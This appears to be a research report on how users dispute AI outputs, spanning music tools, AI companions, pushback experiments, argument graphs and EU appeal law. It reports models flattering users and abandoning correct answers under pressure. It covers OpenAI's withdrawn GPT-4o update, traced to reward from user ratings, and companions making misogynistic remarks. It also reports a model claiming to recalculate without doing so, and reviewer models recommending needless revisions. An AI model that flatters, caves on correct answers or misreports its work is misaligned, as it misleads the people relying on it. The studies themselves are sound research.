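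*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends applying friction selectively, for example by requiring a reason tied to evidence before someone accepts a high-risk change. It warns that experienced reviewers may otherwise learn to enter meaningless text, much like the participant with the repeated letters. Choosing the right moments is difficult, but developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues had fairly clear preferences: 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. Developers might pay more attention to a few such stops a day than to hundreds of prompts, but none of these studies tested this with programmers working on their own code.

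When a prompt does appear, the user's answer could also carry more information. Salerno and colleagues propose that permission systems should distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If a user refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent may reasonably look for another command that does the same job. But the user may have meant that the folder should stay, or only that this command would delete too much, and the agent can't tell which from a plain "no".

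## Disputing how a model interprets a request: studies of music-making, research and companionship

The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in most often because a coding agent had misunderstood the task. Developers can run code and use a failure as evidence of a problem, but there is no such test for a request for "gentle" music, and two people could reasonably expect different things from it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?*, studied what happens when musicians can see and change how a model interprets such words.

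### What does "gentle" mean?

The team built three versions of a music tool on the same model, GPT-4o. The first gave users only the finished music, so they could only reword the prompt. The second also showed the steps the model took to turn their words into music, but users could only read them. The third, Mutelier, let users delete, rewrite or annotate the steps before the next attempt. It also warned them when the music was slipping back towards common defaults, and offered branches that kept the unusual idea.

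The 180 participants were musicians, split equally between those with up to a year of composing experience, those with one to ten years and those with more than ten. Everyone used all three versions for two weeks each, in varying order, with a week off in between. They worked on three set tasks, such as writing an accompaniment to a melody, and a project of their own. The researchers logged every edit, surveyed participants after each version and interviewed six people.

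One of the six, a first-year conservatory student, wanted a piano phrase that was "gentle but slightly unstable, like breathing". The version with hidden reasoning gave her slow broken chords in C major. She tried "fragile" and then "wavering", got the same safe chords, and concluded that the system was deciding for her what "gentle" meant.

In Mutelier she could see that the model took "gentle" to mean a slow tempo, and "unstable" to mean a suspension that resolves. A suspension is a note held over from one chord into the next, where it clashes until it moves to a note that fits. The clash was the tremble she wanted, and resolving it took that away. She objected that the note should keep hanging, deleted the step that resolved it, and added "leave second unresolved" (a second is the clash between two neighbouring notes). The next version kept the clash, and she said it was finally close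 to what she had imagined.

The logged edit changed how the model interpreted "unstable" and kept its interpretation of "gentle", although Hu and colleagues present this as a dispute over "gentle". She had no way of knowing which interpretation was causing the problem until she saw the two side by side.

A songwriter who wanted seven beats to the bar got them only when he could edit the model's reasoning steps. The version with hidden reasoning kept giving him the usual four. The read-only version showed the step that "normalized" irregular rhythms to four beats, so he could see exactly what was wrong, but the music drifted further from his idea. In Mutelier, the editable version, he replaced that step with "keep 7/8 pulse", and the next output had seven beats. Editing didn't always work as well. When a musician who wanted the bare two-note chords of Cantonese opera deleted the step that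 filled them out, the next output only partly reflected the change.

Participants rated Mutelier highest for letting them question and redirect it, and the version with hidden reasoning lowest. This was close to inevitable, because one item was about whether they could challenge specific steps of the reasoning, which nobody can do when the steps are hidden. The paper presents the average ratings only as charts, and the researchers didn't have independent listeners compare the music.

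The logs are better evidence because they record what changed after an edit. The displayed steps may not be the model's real reasoning, but if deleting one changes the music, the user has at least found something that affects it. The student never typed "leave the suspension unresolved" into the version with hidden reasoning, though. That instruction might have worked there too, in which case Mutelier helped her mainly by giving her the words. A music teacher who used Mutelier to protect a harsh chord said the dispute was "also against my own vagueness". GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer one may keep seven beats when asked, but no model can determine which kind of gentleness someone has in mind.

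Other researchers have built similar controls for general questions. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents Hippo, which shows a model's reasoning as a tree that users can add to, edit or cut. In *Vis-CoT* (2025), users can flag a doubtful step, remove it along with everything that depends on it, or insert their own. *Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a similar editing tool that has reached an invitation-only trial on a public platform.

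### Twelve researchers and their diaries

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked users what they would want to change, whereas Mutelier's designers decided what people could edit. The team, based mainly at Delft University of Technology, recruited 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. For two weeks, participants kept diaries of moments when a language model's answer "didn't quite fit the situation" and what they did about it. Each then joined one of four workshops lasting about three hours.

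Many entries described plain errors, such as invented authors, wrong quotations, and code that ChatGPT called bulletproof although it didn't work. Others were closer to the dispute over "gentle". One participant who asked for publications on movements against slavery got mostly American material. Another wanted advice on handling distress among the people they were studying, and the model suggested that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis went against the study's approach of learning from lived experience. A few participants reported no mismatches.

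Plain failures were also the main problem in a larger sample. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) examined 593 chatbot outputs and found that the most frequent problem was inattention, largely because the chatbot failed to account for what it had already written and repeated itself. Users don't want to negotiate over errors such as repetition or invented quotations, and a better model should make fewer of them.

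The diarists usually responded by rewording the prompt. One asked for a shorter answer without "redundant pretentious words", another added articles and told the model to forget certain terms, and a third tried "a bit of angry wording". One diarist started a new chat so that earlier text wouldn't affect the answer. Another knew no prompting tricks and wasn't interested in learning any.

In the workshops, participants discussed which values the mismatches had put at risk, such as research integrity. They then chose pictures to represent how they wanted to work with a model. One picked goat herding because goats wander off for no clear reason. Finally, they designed controls. One participant imagined a world map of the places an answer drew on, with a compass to point the model somewhere else, and one asked for a button to tell the model to shut up. Others wanted sliders to balance competing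 values, or a way to rewind a conversation to the point where it went wrong.

Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that several proposals did not specify how they would work. The compass is fairly clear, because someone who points it at Brazil presumably wants Brazilian publications. A slider between values is less clear. One participant talked about trading reliability against sustainability, but moving that slider would need a definite effect, such as switching to a smaller model that uses less electricity and makes more mistakes. Deleting a step in Mutelier had a definite effect because each step affected the music. The Delft paper lists existing techniques that could connect such controls to a model, but the team hasn't built or tested any of them.

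Asking users a question may often work better than giving them a slider. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared how models and people carried out 30 everyday tasks, and suggests that assistants ask about values before they start, for instance how much the user usually tips. Most people could answer that more easily than they could set a slider for generosity.

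Some participants preferred not to use the model at all. This was clearest in a group whose members worked with vulnerable people and saw withdrawal as a deliberate choice, not a failure. In another group, one person proposed a daily limit on use, and another wanted a guide to help users consider when the model was likely to be useful.

### Correcting a companion

Users find it harder to walk away from a system that plays a friend or partner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Most of them used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, but specialised apps such as Character.AI and Replika give the model a personality and a continuing relationship with the user.

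*User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2024) examines what users of these apps do when a companion makes a biased remark. The researchers analysed 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, 48 of them about misogyny. One companion had refused to listen to a user because "You're just a woman." They also interviewed 20 people who had tried to correct a companion. All had used such apps for more than six months and at least five hours a week. During the interviews, participants tried again to correct a companion while thinking aloud.

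| Strategy | Interviewees who used it | How well they thought it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, regenerate or rewrite replies | 11 | Briefly; the remarks often came back |
| Give low ratings | 9 | One rating does little, but many might help |
| Reason with the companion | 11 | Better in the long run, but slow |
| Persuade it gently | 6 | Better in the long run |
| Express anger | 7 | Sometimes, at an emotional cost |
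| Change the character's settings | 8 | Fewer such remarks, though old conversations still had an influence |
| Step out of the role-play | At least 4 | A quick apology, but no lasting change |

Stepping out of the role-play is a convention from online games, where players speak as themselves by adding a note in brackets. The companion often apologised at once, also in brackets, and later made similar remarks in character.

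Interviewees generally had the most faith in patient argument, which one compared to raising a child. But one user who had made a companion gentler over many conversations found that it made discriminatory remarks again when they used a new account. The improvement probably depended on the text of that user's own conversations, so other users would not have seen it. The study also measured only users' beliefs about short-term effects. Models tend to give in under pressure, and in *Model vs. User* (2026), a test with simulated users, the assistant tended to follow whichever value the user was pushing. A companion that changes its position after an hour of argument may therefore be responding more to the user's persistence than to their reasons.

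Anger could be costly. Two interviewees argued with a companion for several hours without changing it, and one ended up "mentally and physically exhausted".

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, tested Minion, a tool to help users with such arguments. It adds a help button to two companion websites. When the user clicks it, GPT-4o drafts four replies in different styles, chosen from eight that range from gentle persuasion to ultimatums. In the paper's example, a companion playing a boyfriend objects to the user's short skirt. She picks a reply that offers to dress "a bit more conservatively", which concedes part of what she was defending. After more argument, he accepts that she can wear what she wants.

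Over a week, 22 people worked through 274 staged conflicts with AI companions and resolved all but 16. Xiao and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as a success rate. There was no comparison group, participants judged the outcome themselves, and a conflict counted as resolved even if the companion might return to the same behavior the next day. The conversations averaged about 24 messages, and the longest had 81. Participants found disputes about horror films or junk food fairly easy to settle. Disputes about discrimination were much harder, partly because some companions had prejudiced characters by design. One frequent user of Minion noticed he was copying its phrases and said it felt like two AIs talking.

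### Do users notice when the model sets the aim?

All these people knew something was wrong, but a hobbyist in the music study was less sure. He had asked for something bright with unusual colours and kept getting piano in C major. After a few tries he thought "maybe that's what 'bright' means" and stopped asking for other instruments. He now wanted what the model produced by default, so he no longer had anything to dispute.

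Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, measured how much models shape people's goals. Their method, CoTrace, divides a goal, such as a day's itinerary in Manhattan, into requirements that someone could check, such as a rest stop after lunch. A language model then scores how far each earlier contribution to the conversation influenced each requirement:

a party's share in setting a requirement = the sum of the influence scores of its goal-setting contributions

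In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, models accounted for 11% to 26% of the goal-setting. This includes indirect influence, as when a model's question or suggestion led the user to ask for something new. Models rarely chose the overall aim but supplied many of the details, including 47% of the requirements in data analysis and 38% in planning.

Vague requests leave more for the model to decide. In simulated conversations, the share of requirements that came from the model rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user was encouraged to give only loose hints. The request "gentle but slightly unstable" was similarly vague, so the model had to choose the tempo, the key and what to do with the suspended note.

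To see whether people notice, the researchers had ten participants plan a trip with a model, then rate each side's contribution on a five-point scale before and after viewing the CoTrace analysis. Nine said the analysis showed them something they had missed. One participant agreed with the results but said they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

The shift of nearly two points in perceptions reported in the paper's abstract concerns who did the work, not who set the goals. Participants lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the task by 1.8 points. On average, they rated their own goal-setting 0.2 points higher than before, and the model's 0.4 points lower. Individual ratings of the model's goal-setting moved by 1.6 points on average, but in both directions, so people were probably unsure to begin with. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the screen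 may also have influenced participants.

Users seem to overlook details that a model adds, but this small study doesn't show that they mistake the model's main aims for their own. Many of these details are harmless, and a traveller may welcome the rest stop. An unnoticed detail matters more when it contains a judgement, such as treating American sources as the whole literature on slavery. But asking users to approve every detail would bring back the long plans and constant prompts that people stop reading.

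### Who should do the correcting?

It is fair to ask why users should spend hours on these disputes when the companies that build the systems could prevent many of them. Fan and colleagues warn that relying on users may let companies avoid their own duty to reduce bias. Relying on users also favours people with more technical skill or emotional energy. Xiao and colleagues call the users' effort "unilateral safety work", because an AI companion has nothing at stake in the argument, may not retain earlier agreements, and can produce an apology for which nobody is accountable. They accept that their own tool could make this work seem normal.

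The usual reply is that help can be optional. Several of the Delft participants said they wouldn't always want to intervene, and Arzberger and colleagues propose asking for users' input only when it is likely to matter, such as when the stakes are high. Some of Minion's users liked deciding when to ask for help, and one contrasted this choice with the warnings that platforms display without permission.

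Optional tools work well for matters of taste, because a musician who doesn't bother to edit the steps gets a dull phrase, which does no harm. They are inadequate for insults, because an AI companion stays contemptuous if the user chooses not to argue with it. They also don't help people who, like the hobbyist, have stopped noticing that there is anything to correct.

Xiao and colleagues make a similar distinction. They support tools for ordinary disagreements if people use them by choice and find the arguing worthwhile. They want platforms to take responsibility for discrimination and for conflicts that a companion's character makes impossible to settle. That seems right, though a rule for everyone would have to allow for people who enjoy role-playing opposite a snob or a villain. Platforms can also make conflicts worse. In the 146 complaints that Xiao and colleagues analysed before building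 Minion, many users resented filters, deleted messages and forced restarts, which could erase a shared history along with the offending remark.

People can also always stop using a model, but some lose more by it than others. A researcher who stops gives up some convenience, while one person Fan and colleagues interviewed knew that deleting the conversation would solve the problem but couldn't let go of the memories in it.

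## Arguing with a model: pushback in chat and structured argument

When an AI companion changes its response to what the user wants after an hour of argument, it is hard to tell whether the user's reasons or persistence caused the change. Questions with known answers are easier to study because researchers can check whether a model that changes its answer has corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer.

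Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user doesn't know which 80, so they reply to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If the model fixes 15 of the 20 wrong answers and abandons 12 of the 80 right ones, 83 end up right. If it fixes the same 15 but abandons 20 right ones, 75 end up right, five fewer than if the user had said nothing.

The outcome depends on two rates. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, 75% in both cases. The cave rate is the share of right answers that it abandons, 15% in the first case and 25% in the second. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines them in a simple rule, where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the correction rate and k the cave rate:

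change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Challenging every answer helps only if the model's accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the correction rate (how often a challenge turns a wrong answer right) and k is the cave rate (how often it turns a right answer wrong). At 80% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than four times the cave rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times the cave rate, so challenging every answer does more damage with a better model unless that model also has a much lower cave rate.

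Many tests of sycophancy report only how often a model changes its answer, which can't show whether the challenges helped. A model that changed 27 answers might have corrected 15 and made 12 wrong, as above, or corrected 7 and made 20 wrong, which would leave 67 right.

### Room to work out the answer again

In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that simply asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Lee's experiment shows that the result of such a challenge depends heavily on how much the model is allowed to write before giving its final answer.

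Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Each model answered, received the challenge quoted above, replied freely and then gave a final letter. Lee limited the length of the replies in tokens (words and word fragments). The figures below are percentages, except for the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Model and test | Reply limit | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
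|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 59.0 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

The short limit cut most replies off before the model had gone through the question again. Longer replies raised the correction rate a lot and changed the cave rate much less, so both Qwen models went from losing accuracy to gaining it. The two changes for OLMo-2 could be chance, but they fit the rule. OLMo-2's accuracy on ARC was already above the break-even point of 74.2%.

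An apology did not reliably show that the model had changed its answer. On MMLU, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up only a fifth of its correct answers.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, the user in the example would go from 80 right answers to 48 or 49. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without new information lead models to abandon right answers to short factual questions but not to correct wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), which used disagreement from simulated peers instead of a user, found that step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce harmful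 changes while preserving useful ones.

The type of question probably explains part of the difference. A model can redo a calculation or compare four options again, but if it never learned who composed a concerto, it can't work out the name by writing a longer reply. Multiple choice also makes lucky corrections more likely, because a model that drops a wrong answer and picks at random from the other three options will be right a third of the time. An open question has many more possible wrong answers.

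### Giving the model a reason

A model should respond differently to "you're wrong" and to a document that proves it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two responses separately in four small open models. A simulated user challenged right answers by suggesting a wrong one and asking if the model was sure, while a model that answered wrongly received a note with evidence for the right answer. For example, a model that had credited Tchaikovsky with a violin concerto received a sentence about Max Bruch's concerto. Another version presented the same note as the user's own opinion.

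| Average over four sets of questions (%) | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers fixed by a reference note | Wrong answers fixed by the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Every model made less use of evidence that came from the user. All except Qwen3 also abandoned right answers after a bare assertion more often than they accepted a user's evidence. That comparison isn't exact, because the user's evidence was tested on questions the models had first got wrong, which were harder. Some notes may also have been unhelpful, since on questions about common misconceptions they fixed less than 20% of any model's wrong answers, however they were presented.

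Training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, such training lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1 abandoned right answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate at which it learned from evidence by about 50 points. Training for both aims together reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. Lee found the same problem when altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity. The strongest setting cut caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Telling the model to keep its answer unless it had grounds to change it left both rates about the same.

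A test that counts only abandoned answers would rate the stubborn version as an improvement. A test can also wrongly count corrections as failures. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on algebra and medical questions, with rebuttals that ranged from plain contradiction to an invented citation. If the first answer was wrong, the rebuttal argued for the right one. They reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, but three quarters of those were changes from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) objects to using one label for both justified and unjustified changes.

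The percentages in *SycEval* are shares of all cases, so they can't serve as the two rates in Lee's rule. The breakdown by subject is more useful. When the rebuttal followed the answer in the same conversation, 94% of the changes in algebra were corrections, compared with 51% in medicine. The difference partly depends on how many answers were right beforehand, but it is what one would expect if models can recheck algebra but not medical facts. Rebuttals with invented citations produced the most changes from right to wrong.

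Models can also be both stubborn and easily swayed. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemma 3 became more confident in an answer because they had already given it, yet gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants and found that being willing to change an answer doesn't imply being able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

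### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The release finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

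OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model's responses during training. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

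The tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the trial and later said this was "the wrong call".

Ratings are the easiest way to object to an answer, and some users of companion apps hoped that many low ratings would change a companion's behaviour. The GPT-4o episode suggests that ratings can change a model for everyone, though in an unwelcome direction. A rating records whether someone liked a reply, and a user who is wrong may well give a thumbs-down to an accurate correction. A company that rewards its model for approval may therefore teach it to stop correcting people.

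OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked positive. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, it also promised a choice of default personalities and ways to give feedback during a conversation. These give users more influence over tone, but someone who chooses a blunter personality still doesn't know whether the model will keep a correct answer when they dispute it.

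### What newer models do

In the largest recent experiment, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 short replays on eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each, the model received a question, an earlier answer (usually its own) and one line from the user, and then answered again. A matching replay left out the user's line, which separates the effect of pressure from ordinary variation between answers. Most of the models ran with little or no reasoning before they replied, so they may do better with more.

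One set of questions was 240 short moral stories, for which Huang and Zhang assumed no right answer. The ranking of models depended on whether the user stated the opposite view or only questioned the answer. The table shows the percentage-point increase in changed verdicts.

| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
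| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. The results in this table support that claim for mild questioning but contradict it for stated opinions. The claim and the table can both be right because tests of sycophancy cover many behaviours, so a buyer who reads "less sycophantic" should ask which kind of pressure the company applied.

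Pressure had the most effect on stories where a model had given different verdicts when asked repeatedly. On the ten most uncertain stories for Sonnet 5, stating the opposite view raised its rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 percentage points. A model has good reason to reconsider a close judgement, but it shouldn't side with the user almost every time. Pressure did not shift Opus 5's verdicts at any level of uncertainty.

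Six models also did arithmetic problems, where Huang and Zhang could check who was right. Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged. Under four of the six politely worded challenges, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working. In one transcript it wrote that it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value. When the user stated the opposite view, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

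Huang and Zhang also replaced Sonnet 4.6's answers with full written derivations, some correct and some with a deliberate error. Under two forms of questioning, the model corrected the faulty derivation 57% and 38% of the time and abandoned the correct one 6% and 4% of the time. In the example of 100 answers, those rates would raise the number of correct answers from 80 to about 87 and 84, respectively. These figures come from 21 types of problem and a single model. Adding a faulty derivation to a wrong answer also made the model defend that answer more, so written reasons can also make errors harder to correct.

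A single challenge is a mild test compared with the arguments some users have with AI companions. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user pressures the model for up to 25 turns. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that a device worked by detecting metal. It still fully maintained this explanation in turn 9 but abandoned it in turn 12.

Some models have the opposite fault. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked models to review research methods and found that they almost never gave a confident user false reassurance. Instead, the models mostly recommended revising sound passages. An author who accepts every criticism from such a reviewer is giving in to unfounded objections, as a model does when it caves to a user.

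### Turning the reasons into a graph

When a chat model changes its answer, the user can't tell which of their points changed it, or whether repeating one would have worked just as well. The position paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that when an objection succeeds, a contestable system must be able to revise how it decides, and that computational argumentation is well suited to this. This older branch of AI represents reasons as a graph of arguments that support or attack one another, and calculates which conclusions stand.

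In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. A larger version adds arguments for and against each of those. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD then calculates the strength of the claim, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

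The formula first combines all supporters into one number, S, and all attackers into another, A:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − first strength) × (1 − second strength) × …

It then moves the claim up or down from its starting strength, b:

- if S is greater than A: b + (1 − b) × (S − A)
- if A is greater than S: b − b × (A − S)
- if they are equal: b

Take the calendar assistant from the start of this report, and the claim "The phone call can stay on Thursday", with a neutral starting strength of 0.5. "Trains have reception" supports it at 0.8, and "This line runs through tunnels" attacks it at 0.6:

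0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6

The call stays. Now the user adds a second attacker, "The call is confidential", at 0.5. The attackers' combined strength is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which equals the supporter's, so the claim returns to 0.5. That is already a "false", by the narrowest possible margin, since a true claim has to score above 0.5. Then the user checks a coverage map and lowers "Trains have reception" to 0.4:

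0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.3

The verdict is now clearly against keeping the call on Thursday, and the user can see how much each change contributed. The displayed numbers fully determine the verdict, unlike a model's visible reasoning steps.

In an example from the paper, the model Mixtral wrongly labelled a claim false because it gave a fallacious attacking argument a strength of 0.9. Lowering the strength to 0.5 changed the verdict to true. Freedman and colleagues also prove that strengthening or adding an argument for the claim can never lower its score, and that doing the same for an argument against it can never raise the score. The proof covers only the direction of the change, so a good objection may still be too weak to reverse a verdict.

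### Does the graph find the right answer?

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows their accuracy figures, averaged over seven models, for graphs with one supporter and one attacker.

| Method (% correct) | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "true or false?" | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Reason step by step first | 74 | 68 | 62 |
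| Ask for confidence in the claim | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Graph, starting from the model's confidence | 74 | 66 | 58 |
| Graph, starting from 0.5 | 67 | 60 | 55 |

The version that starts from the model's confidence is about as accurate as ordinary prompting, which supports the paper's claim that contestability need not reduce accuracy. But it is within about a point of using the model's confidence alone, so on average the arguments added almost nothing to accuracy. When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and the arguments alone decide, accuracy is five or six points lower than with a plain question, and only slightly better than chance on the medical claims.

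This weakens the case for the graph as a way to dispute the model's verdict. In the graph's more accurate form, much of the verdict comes from a starting score that the model gives no reasons for, so the user can change the number but has nothing to argue against. Larger models don't obviously solve this. GPT-4o got 85% of the medical claims right when asked directly, 83% with a graph that started from its own confidence, and 74% with one that started from a neutral score. These models are now old, and Freedman and colleagues suggest training models specifically to write and rate arguments, so a current system might do better.

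### Finding which link to change

A person may know what result they want without knowing which part of a large graph to dispute. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with graphs in which every link also has a weight from 0 to 1. An argument's strength measures how believable it is, and the weight of its link measures how relevant the argument is. Someone might accept that the call is confidential but consider this irrelevant because they have booked a private compartment.

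Their method starts with the desired strength of the claim. It calculates how much a small change in each link's weight would move the claim, adjusts the weights in the helpful direction, and repeats until the claim reaches the target. The train example can show this one link at a time, starting when the claim stands at 0.5, with one supporter at 0.8, the tunnel attacker at 0.6, the confidentiality attacker at 0.5, and every weight at 1. A small change in the supporter's weight would move the claim by 0.4 times as much, compared with 0.15 for the tunnels and 0.1 for confidentiality. The claim is most sensitive to the supporter's weight, but that weight is already at the maximum. To raise the claim to 0.6, the user could cut the tunnel link's weight to a third or the confidentiality link's to zero.

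Both changes produce the same verdict, and the calculation can't show which is justified. That matters little in the paper's main example, a film recommender whose weights represent how much someone cares about acting or themes. If a viewer dislikes a recommendation, working backwards from the result they prefer is a sensible way to learn their taste. But a lender who started with a refusal and worked backwards to weights that produce it would be inventing a rationale. Yin and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs that imitate recommender systems and neural networks. It reached the target strengths efficiently, but the tests didn't involve real people disputing a result.

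### A dispute with rules

Argument graphs with strengths treat an argument as a matter of degree, but many official decisions depend on rules and exceptions. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the system.

Suppose someone applies for a youth loan. The representative says the application should fail, without giving a reason. The applicant says it should succeed. The representative must then justify the refusal, and replies that the applicant is over 18. The applicant answers that unemployed people under 25 also qualify. If the loan's rules contain that exception, it defeats the general rule. The representative then points to an identity card that gives the applicant's age as 26. Arguments from the data are normally the strongest, but the applicant can still object that the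 system misread the card.

The dialogue ends when one side can't produce a strong enough reply, and the appeal succeeds if that side is the representative. Applicants may also object that the decision is unfair, that the lender approved someone with the same circumstances, or that it applied the wrong rule. Repeating an objection gains nothing, which is an advantage over chatting with a model that gives way to repeated pushback. The institution has to define in advance which types of argument and evidence count, although Dignum and colleagues want that list to be open to challenge too.

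### Who sets the strengths?

Traceable arithmetic is useful only if its inputs are reasonable, and in Freedman and colleagues' system the model supplies them. In one example, about the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model gave a strength of 0.70 to an attacking argument that begins "Without access to precise historical records", although lacking records is hardly evidence that no ban took place. Freedman and colleagues accept that such ratings are subjective and expect people's ratings to vary widely too.

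If users have to persuade the model to change a rating, each change raises all the problems of pushback in chat. If they can change ratings themselves, the system will follow a mistaken edit as reliably as a correct one. That may be acceptable for someone's own calendar. In a dispute over a loan, both sides would want to set the ratings, so someone else, perhaps a human reviewer, would have to decide.

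Users could also game the formula without changing any existing rating. DF-QuAD treats every argument as a separate reason, even if five of them repeat the same point. Five attackers each rated 0.3 have a combined strength of about 0.83, enough to outweigh a supporter at 0.8. A person who rewords one poor objection five times would reverse the verdict in a case that starts at 0.5. A system could merge arguments that mean the same thing, but a person or another model would have to judge which ones do.

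None of these three designs has been tested with real users. Freedman and colleagues said they planned human evaluations, Yin and colleagues used artificial graphs, and Dignum and colleagues published their dialogue as a proposal. A trial could use the two rates from the chat experiments, measuring how many wrong verdicts people correct and how many right ones they overturn. It should include people who are confident but mistaken, since He and colleagues found that people who could edit an agent's plan often made a correct one worse.

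## Appeals against automated decisions: experiments and European law

When a company's software removes a post, refuses a loan or suspends a driver, the person affected needs someone with the power to reverse the decision, whereas a person arguing with a chat model only has to persuade the model. European Union law provides several ways to seek a reversal. The best documented is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, because platforms and dispute bodies publish how many appeals they decide and who wins.

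### One photo, from removal to restoration

In 2025, Facebook removed a picture by a photographer from Czechia who takes artistic nudes. The photographer had blurred both nipples, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes the case. The centre, based in Ireland, is one of eleven organisations that national regulators have certified to settle such disputes. The report doesn't state whether software or a moderator removed the picture, or whether the photographer complained to Meta first, but the law provides the same steps either way.

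The first step is notice under Article 17, which requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons that gives the facts and the rule it relied on, discloses any use of automation, and explains how to challenge the decision.

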